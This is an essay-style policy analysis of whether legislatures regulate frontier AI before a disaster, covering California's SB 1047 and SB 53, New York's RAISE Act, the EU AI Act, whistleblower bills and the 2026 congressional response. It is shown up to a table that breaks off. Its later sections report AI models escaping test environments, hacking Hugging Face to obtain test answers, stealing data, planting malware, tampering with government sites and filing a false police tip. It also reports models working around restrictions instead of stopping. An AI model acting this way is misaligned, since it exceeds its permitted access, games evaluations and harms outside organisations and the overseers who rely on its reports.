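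Concern for children has so far helped wider AI regulation most clearly by protecting existing state laws. In summer 2025 Republican leaders tried to discourage states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn negotiated a compromise but then abandoned it, arguing that Congress should not block the states before it had passed protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Concern for children was one of several reasons, alongside musicians' rights and the states' own powers, but the vote also protected state AI laws unrelated to children.

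The opposite worry is that families' stories will draw attention to narrow rules and let legislators feel they have dealt with AI. President Trump's December 2025 order gives this some support. It called for a national law to override many state AI laws, but exempted those on child safety. Such an exemption can satisfy bereaved parents while the administration still opposes rules on testing advanced models. Some people think narrow rules are better. Ambrose, who works at a technology policy think tank, wants targeted safeguards for documented harms and warns against moral panic.

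There is little sign yet that narrow AI laws keep broader ones from passing. California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI developers, two weeks before SB 243, its law on companion chatbots. New York passed the RAISE Act, which is similar to SB 53, in a year when it also regulated companion chatbots. There is also little sign that victims' families were responsible for the passage of SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since both came from separate bills about catastrophic risk. The two kinds of legislation seem to have advanced mostly independently, with different sponsors and different arguments.

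Future victims may not resemble these. In *AI risks are here*, Jedidiah Bracy (2026) reported on a panel about which shocks would make governments regulate AI. Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said that society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute pointed out that causation is hard to prove when the evidence is a private conversation between one user and a chatbot. Tumbler Ridge is unusual because employees saw the danger in advance, discussed it and left a record. If a court finds that OpenAI's leaders overruled them, legislators will have a reason to regulate how AI companies handle internal warnings, as well as what their chatbots say to children.

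## Frontier AI laws passed without a disaster

Claim C is that lawmakers will not act on crises at AI companies before a material disaster. Between May 2024 and December 2025, the European Union, California and New York all adopted laws on catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models, although no AI system had yet caused a catastrophe. These laws are the strongest evidence against the claim, but they all require less of companies than their original supporters wanted.

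### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from, for example, a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the model's computing cost, and up to 30% for later violations.

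AI safety groups sponsored the bill, and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress. In August 2024 Wiener removed from the bill a proposed state agency for frontier models, criminal penalties for lying to it, and much of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Both chambers passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

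Newsom's veto message objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he also agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". The veto is therefore weak support for claim C, because the legislature had passed a bill with real liability before any disaster, and Newsom himself opposed waiting for one.

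### What survived in SB 53

Wiener tried again in January 2025 with SB 53. At first it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster, and the state Senate passed it 37 to 0. That June, a group of experts Newsom had appointed after the veto published its findings, and Wiener added duties for developers based on the report.

*SB 53* (2025), an official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written just before the final votes, lists the bill's supporters and opponents. The sponsors were Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. Anthropic supported the bill, along with labour and AI safety groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless the legislature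 amended it.

The legislature amended the bill twice within about a week. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*) that the governor's office, technology companies, advocates, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener's office could not say who had asked for particular edits. The negotiators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the annual revenue at which a company owes the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million. Companies' assessments of models in internal use now go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of being made public.

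Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. A large frontier AI developer must now publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

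SB 53 sets no standard for how safe a model must be. A company whose framework allows it to release a risky model can comply by describing that framework accurately and following it. This is the main difference from SB 1047, since SB 53 still covers only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for leaving out smaller models, but he signed SB 53, which also leaves them out, so that objection can't fully explain his veto. The cost to developers, which is lower under SB 53, probably mattered at least as much.

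### A catastrophe defined by numbers

A legislature that acts before a disaster has to describe the disaster in advance. The text of the law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in an online archive of AI legislation, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes:

- death or serious injury to more than 50 people
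- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

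Nobody can say who the 51 people in this definition would be. That makes the law a good example of what James Q. Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, with a few companies paying to protect everyone else. The number was negotiated. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version set it at more than 100 people, so the final law is stricter on this point.

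The definition leaves out nearly everyone who has lost something from an AI company's failure so far. The Tumbler Ridge attacker killed eight people and injured 27, which is below the threshold, and ChatGPT did none of the three things the law lists. Teenagers who die after confiding in a chatbot die in separate incidents, so the law would not add their deaths together to reach 51. Investors' losses don't count either, because the law excludes any fall in the value of shares. WorldCom's shareholders lost more than $180 billion, and none of it would count toward the law's $1 billion threshold. The exclusion is sensible, since otherwise an ordinary market decline could qualify as a catastrophe, but it means California's legislators were protecting a very different group of people from the one Congress had in mind in 2002.

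The incident-reporting rules depend more on actual victims. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident count only if harm has occurred. For example, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that escaped and read a bank's files without injuring anyone would not meet that test. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, point out that this clause decides whether a developer has to report anything before harm occurs.

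### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act came from Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman who had worked in the technology industry, and Andrew Gounardes, a Democratic state senator. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stronger than SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Technology investors and trade groups fought the bill, and a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress.

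Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it. The final version drops the ban on release and mostly follows California's law. Sidhu and colleagues note that it adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. It is tougher than California's law in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in January 2027.

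The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. It was originally meant to regulate particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The European Parliament later added rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these with voluntary codes, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. They won some concessions, but the rules remained binding. The law presumes that any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train has "systemic risk". Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

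Harm to actual victims did help motivate parts of the AI Act. The Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk scores, and the government resigned over it three months before the Commission proposed the Act. That scandal helped the case for regulating AI in welfare decisions, but it has little to do with the rules on systemic risk.

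### From the exit agreements to whistleblower bills

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are responses to what AI models might do, and neither covers how a board should supervise a chief executive. The whistleblower provisions are the clearest link between a governance crisis and a law.

In June 2024, a month after the press exposed OpenAI's exit agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking about their concerns. They also pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. Some OpenAI employees then complained to the SEC that the company's agreements discouraged staff from contacting regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who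 had worked on whistleblower laws for decades, took up their case.

Wiener started with the whistleblower protections when he had to decide what to save from SB 1047. Under the final SB 53, a company may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Luskin (2025) praised the channels in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but found the protections too weak overall.

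Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. Contractors are no longer covered, and "covered employee" now means someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on something else and happens to see a dangerous test result is not covered. But that engineer still has some protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a company that ignores its published framework is breaking California law, and the state already protects employees who report lawbreaking.

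New York's bill lost its whistleblower section before the legislature voted. The state's labour law, unusually, already covers private employees who report a danger to public health or safety.

Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or to the public's health or safety, even if the company has broken no law. It would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) consider it the strongest proposal of its kind, partly because, unlike California's law, it would not require an employee to show that more than 50 people might be hurt. They argue that the whistleblower rules for finance came too late, after Enron and again after 2008, and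 that the evidence from AI companies is already good enough for Congress to act without a catastrophe.

In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, offered a nearly identical version of the bill, now covering contractors too, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. In July the defence bill stalled over a dispute unrelated to AI, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* reports. In late August Sayidali and colleagues still described both versions as proposals. Grassley's bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before early January 2027.

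California therefore moved from crisis to law fairly quickly, with Newsom signing the law 16 months after the first reports about the exit agreements. This required insiders willing to risk their own money. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of equity, but he kept it, and the public listened to him because of what he knew about OpenAI. Concentrated losses may have helped in one respect, because "sign or lose your shares" is much easier to explain than a weakness in a company's testing procedures, and it made OpenAI look as if it had something to hide.

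### Whether lawmakers should wait for evidence

The main argument against these laws is that governments should not regulate speculative harm. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, and several colleagues made this argument against SB 1047, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz thought that before regulating, governments should understand marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing computer systems. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected to estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, because without past data nobody can check whether 1% is more accurate than 10%.

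This is a serious objection. Rules cost money and can protect large companies from smaller rivals, and a legislature that acted on every frightening forecast would pass many useless laws. Rules for a danger that nobody has observed may also target the wrong thing. The 1933 drug bill, for instance, lacked the safety check that would have stopped Elixir Sulfanilamide four years later.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that some of the missing evidence will appear only if governments require companies to disclose it. Their example is Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong, and it had no commercial reason to. If regulators may act only on published evidence, and companies choose what to publish, companies partly control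 whether anyone regulates them.

Casper and colleagues also argue that a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers more relaxed about warnings. The researchers compare calls for more evidence about AI to tobacco and oil companies' use of scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. This comparison is less convincing than the rest of their case because, although industries have asked for more evidence in bad faith, someone who asks for it in good faith about AI could still be right.

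Their argument works best for rules that produce information. A requirement to publish test results costs a large developer little, and the results are useful even if they show the danger is small. The argument does little to justify SB 1047's liability provisions or a licensing system, which would cost much more if the fears turned out to be wrong. Someone who accepts both the objection and the reply should support something close to SB 53.

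In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that evidence-based policy should draw on "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", including simulations, comparisons with other industries and tests in which researchers try to make a model misbehave. They recommended public disclosure, whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents. They took no side on any bill and acknowledged that experts disagree about how likely severe harm is.

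The report carried weight partly because of who was behind it. Fei-Fei Li, one of its three leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer, had been first author of a 2024 article that asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted far-reaching rules, and Casper and colleagues had criticised that article. Because Li and Bommasani said that governments could act before observing harm, Newsom could support a new bill without seeming to reverse himself. SB 53's opening section cites the report and testimony from legislative hearings as reasons for the law and mentions no accident or victim. There was no great public outcry either. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that the report describes, 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited.

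It's too early to say whether disclosure will produce the evidence that Casper and colleagues hope for. Companies write their own frameworks and may remove trade secrets and security details before publishing them. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services will produce an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

### Whether victims would have made the laws stronger

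Someone who believes claim C could answer that these laws are little evidence against it, because legislators can pass weak rules without victims but need victims to pass anything that companies would mind. The table compares the laws with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act.

| | Sarbanes–Oxley Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Keep accurate accounts and sound internal controls | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
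| Outside check | Independent auditor, under a federal board | No required audit | No required audit, but a new state office | The European Commission can evaluate models |
| Personal certification by executives | Yes | No | No | No |
| Highest penalty | $5 million and 20 years in prison for an executive | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |

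The American AI laws are much weaker than the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes. No executive has to sign anything, so if a framework turns out to be false, the company pays and it may be hard to say who was responsible. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act also made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone who gives law enforcement truthful information about a federal offence. It separately protects whistleblowers from dismissal, and the Supreme Court later extended that protection to employees of a listed company's contractors, a group that California's law leaves out.

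SB 53 lost its audit requirement in the last weeks of the session, with no bereaved parents there to question the change. Victims would plausibly have helped to keep it. But a bill can lose its strongest parts even when bereaved parents support it. In the same weeks, California legislators weakened SB 243, the chatbot law that Megan Garcia had campaigned for, and Newsom vetoed the stricter bill on children's chatbots.

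The EU AI Act is even harder to reconcile with the view that legislators pass only weak laws before a disaster. Its rules on systemic risk were no more a response to victims than SB 53 was, yet the same company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion. SB 1047's penalties would also have grown with the cost of a model, and the bill failed because Governor Newsom vetoed it after both chambers had passed it. If he had signed it, there would now be much less reason to hold this view.

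Part of the gap comes from how much people already knew about the problem. By 2002, accountants had been auditing listed companies under detailed standards for decades, so Congress could tighten an existing system. Nobody has comparable standards for deciding whether an AI model is safe. According to the Assembly committee's analysis of the earlier version of SB 53, legislators had put off the audits until 2030 to give AI auditors time to establish themselves. A disaster might have made legislators less patient, but the auditors would still have needed that time.

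The laws show that claim C is false if it applies to every legislature. It could still be true of the United States Congress, which has passed no similar law and might yet override the state laws.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Since the Senate voted in July 2025 against discouraging state AI laws, the Trump administration has tried to limit them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main steps. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules could displace conflicting state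 laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

None of these steps is a statute, and a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of them. But pressure can weaken or stop state legislation without a court ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the state replaced it with a milder law based mainly on notices to consumers. In Utah, a frontier AI bill from Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had no victims behind it, but it failed because of opposition from the president, a fellow Republican. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator.

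In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal mainly with transparency and incidents, so the bill would at least make it difficult for states to strengthen them. It would also make it difficult for California to restore the audits it dropped.

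On 19 November Trahan proposed instead that federal law set a minimum and that states be allowed to go further. Industry groups still want a single national rulebook, though Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that they have already lost on this issue in the Senate and in Connecticut. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which improves the chances of Trahan's proposal, but Trump could veto it.

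Victims may matter more to whether a state law survives than to whether it passes. The FRONTIER Act would leave state protections for minors in place, and the national law that Trump's order called for would also leave state child safety laws alone. Few politicians want to cancel a law that Megan Garcia campaigned for. SB 53 has no one like her to defend it, because it aims to prevent disasters with more than 50 victims, and nobody can name those victims in advance.

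## Whether the 2026 AI hacking incidents could move Congress without victims

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Over the next three months, the public learned of more cases in which AI models had entered or tampered with outside systems. The models did little lasting damage, so these incidents come closer than any before them to testing claim C, that lawmakers will not act on crises at AI companies before a material disaster. By early December Congress had passed no law in response. But President Trump opposed legislation throughout, so the lack of victims may not be why Congress passed nothing.

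### What the models did and who was harmed

*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes the first two disclosures. Several models that OpenAI was testing, one of them already available to the public, got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the test answers. OpenAI and Hugging Face both noticed suspicious activity. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models had stolen data from one company and planted malware at another, and nobody had noticed at the time.

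On 25 September the *New York Times* reported that over the summer OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had also tampered with websites run by the Education Department, the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Raw Story's *Scorn as rogue AI bots hit Trump agencies* (2026). OpenAI found out much later.

Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable",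 according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Nobody is reported to have died or lost their savings in these incidents. Some companies had to investigate and repair their systems, and one of them lost data, a small but real harm. The Philadelphia tip could have been much worse if detectives had believed it and questioned an innocent person. Most of the incidents were therefore near misses, and the people who came closest to being victims were security engineers and website administrators.

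No victim of the 2026 hacking incidents became a campaigner like the Enron retiree Janice Farmer. A public interest law group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, filed the lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, rather than Hugging Face itself (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group accuses OpenAI of breaking a California computer fraud law and argues that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the models acted on their own.

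The hack also appears to have been a governance crisis as well as a technical failure. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months beforehand. According to company emails the newspaper saw, executives pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. If that's right, OpenAI's managers put other companies' systems at risk after their own employees had warned them.

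### Two bills within days

On 23 July, with the hack in the news, House members put forward two bipartisan bills. One, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require AI companies to build a "kill switch" into their systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu said the bill was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm". Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026) presented the bill as a response to the hack.

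The other was the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would license independent organisations to check whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors had published a longer draft seven weeks earlier, so the hack can't have been the reason for the bill. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recounts that the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyberattacks persuaded Trahan to support a bill. She was responding to a capability the company had described, before she could have known about any harm at Hugging Face.

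This is modest evidence against the idea that legislators need victims to take an interest. It's much weaker evidence about whether they need victims to pass anything. One member can introduce a bill, but passing it takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

In early August, critics blamed the president's ties to the technology industry for the White House's limited response to the incidents, according to Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026).

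### September's rush and the recess

Congress became much more active in the second week of September. An Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI resigned, warning that AI companies were moving too fast. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI that same week.

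Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, counted several new efforts by members of both parties in the week after current and former employees spoke out. The public had known about the hack for about seven weeks by then, so the insiders' warnings seem to have prompted these efforts more than the hack did. But the two causes are hard to separate, because Amodei gave the hack as one of his reasons for slowing down.

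On 15 September Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, writing that the recent hacking had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage AI agents could do. The next day Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan push in the House for urgent regulation. The group's appeal, quoted in the headline of Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026), opposed waiting for the kind of event that lawmakers need according to claim C. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the coming recess until the House had passed safeguards.

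Johnson had already signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the November elections. He told CNN that Congress should not "smother American innovation". Trump wrote that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus to Trump's opposition. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance of a law before the elections was essentially gone. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the House floor.

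Some of the doubt was about Congress itself. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other things Congress had failed to do, including passing a budget, and asked ABC News, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" A Congress that struggles to fund the government may also fail to regulate AI, however many people AI has hurt.

### A voluntary version of Sarbanes–Oxley

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give the staff who do this enough authority, bring in independent auditors, and have an independent board committee review the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". According to Duball, the White House announced no way to enforce it, and Trump continued to oppose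 legislation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the agreement as a start.

Like the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, the promises rely on internal controls, an outside auditor and independent directors, but the agreement lacks the Act's federal board and prison sentences. Each company hires its own auditor, and a company that hides a bad result risks mainly embarrassment.

The agreement had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

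| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a group of its own staff to watch for safety problems |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical controls on its models |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check that the company is keeping its promises |

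The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Even so, a series of near misses led the largest American developers to promise to change how they govern themselves, which the deaths of chatbot users had not done. This doesn't refute claim C, because executives and a president acted, not a legislature. The agreement could make a law less likely by letting members of Congress say that the companies are dealing with the problem. It could also help a later law by giving AI auditors the experience that California's legislators thought the auditors still needed.

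### Hawley's hospital and bank

The day after the White House meeting, Hawley chaired a Senate subcommittee hearing on hacking by AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists five witnesses. Chris Painter and Marius Hobbhahn run organisations that test AI models, Paul Ohm teaches law at Georgetown University, Kurt Gaudette works for the security company Dragos, and Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. No witness came to describe a personal loss, unlike at the Enron hearings or the hearing a year earlier with parents whose children had died. Altman declined an invitation, as Enron's Kenneth Lay had in 2001, though OpenAI said it had received it only the Friday before.

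The hearing was about real incidents, but it's hard to make anyone angry about a tampered website. Hawley described hypothetical victims instead. He said the makers of an AI product should be responsible if they build it recklessly and it does serious damage, and he gave examples that had not happened, "they crash a hospital ER, they shut down a bank". In the second case, he added, people would be unable to get their money.

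Hawley's hypothetical victims were much like Enron's. Patients turned away from an emergency room, or customers who could not reach their savings, would know what they had lost and could probably find out why. His scenario was also easier to believe than the end of humanity, which survey participants regard as terrible but unlikely, because a hospital shutdown is a small step from what the models had already done.

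This suggests that an experienced politician thinks people need to picture someone losing something. It isn't evidence that he is right, or that the person has to be real. His choice also had a more practical reason, because the day before he had announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Liability law mostly compensates people after they have been hurt, so such a bill is hard to explain without describing someone with a claim. Supporters of the testing bill don't have this problem, since a test is useful even if it finds nothing wrong.

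Ohm wanted Congress to go further and adopt strict liability, under which a developer would pay for damage even if it had been careful. He also pointed out that hacking laws, which lawmakers wrote with human offenders in mind, often require proof of intent. These proposals could make companies more careful in advance because they might have to pay, though a near miss causes little damage for them to pay for.

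An imagined victim can't answer a senator's questions or come back six months later, as Farmer did. Opponents can also imagine their own victims. Scott told the hearing that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life", and Joni Ernst of Iowa worried about falling behind China. The senators were comparing one future harm with another, and nobody in the room had suffered either. A real hospital patient would have made the danger Hawley described more concrete, but wouldn't have settled whether regulation helps China.

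### Outages without an agreed cause

Something close to Hawley's second example then happened. In October, *Rogue AI Agents Accessing U.S. Bank Accounts* (Leeman, 2026) reported that major banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. The banks rushed to block the agents and update their terms of service, according to *AI Bots Are Spontaneously Accessing People’s Bank Accounts* (Houghtaling, 2026). But an agent can enter an account without taking anything, and customers who have lost no money have little harm to describe to Congress.

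The disruption in November was much larger. On 12 November Microsoft's email and other services failed around the world. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country, for only the second time since the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 16 November problems at JPMorgan Chase interrupted online banking and payments for hours. That evening Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that he believed AI had caused the failures, citing a contact in the technology industry whom he would not name.

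Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, compared this with the organisations' explanations. The FAA said a flood of data had destabilised old air traffic equipment. Microsoft blamed a software bug, heavier traffic and reduced server capacity, and ruled out AI agents. Chase also blamed a software bug. Mullin himself said the incidents were unrelated and that he was 98% certain they were not a cyberattack. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry who was stuck in Newark for almost 48 hours, also suspected AI and doubted that the companies were being fully open. He offered no proof, but said outside researchers might be able to investigate using public logs.

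Travellers and bank customers suffered real losses that week, mostly of time. But they could not act as victims of AI unless they knew AI was responsible, and the best available explanations suggest it wasn't. Tracing a failure to a particular model may remain difficult as more companies use AI to write and repair their software. Large losses without an agreed cause help reformers much less than the Enron losses did, because Enron's bankruptcy and false accounts left no doubt which company had failed.

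### The elections and stronger bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026). *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well, and the AI industry's groups did poorly. Members of Congress could reasonably conclude that supporting regulation is politically safe, even if few voters chose them because of it.

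Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in value in the days after the elections. Investors lost much more than anyone did in the hacking incidents, but some had sold because they feared what the new Congress would do to the industry. They would be more likely to oppose an AI law than to campaign for one.

On 19 November Beyer, Sara Jacobs of California and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer also cited recent incidents (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The near misses had at least become part of the case for a bill.

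*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI developers as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Developers would be liable for unintended actions against outsiders, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |
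| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
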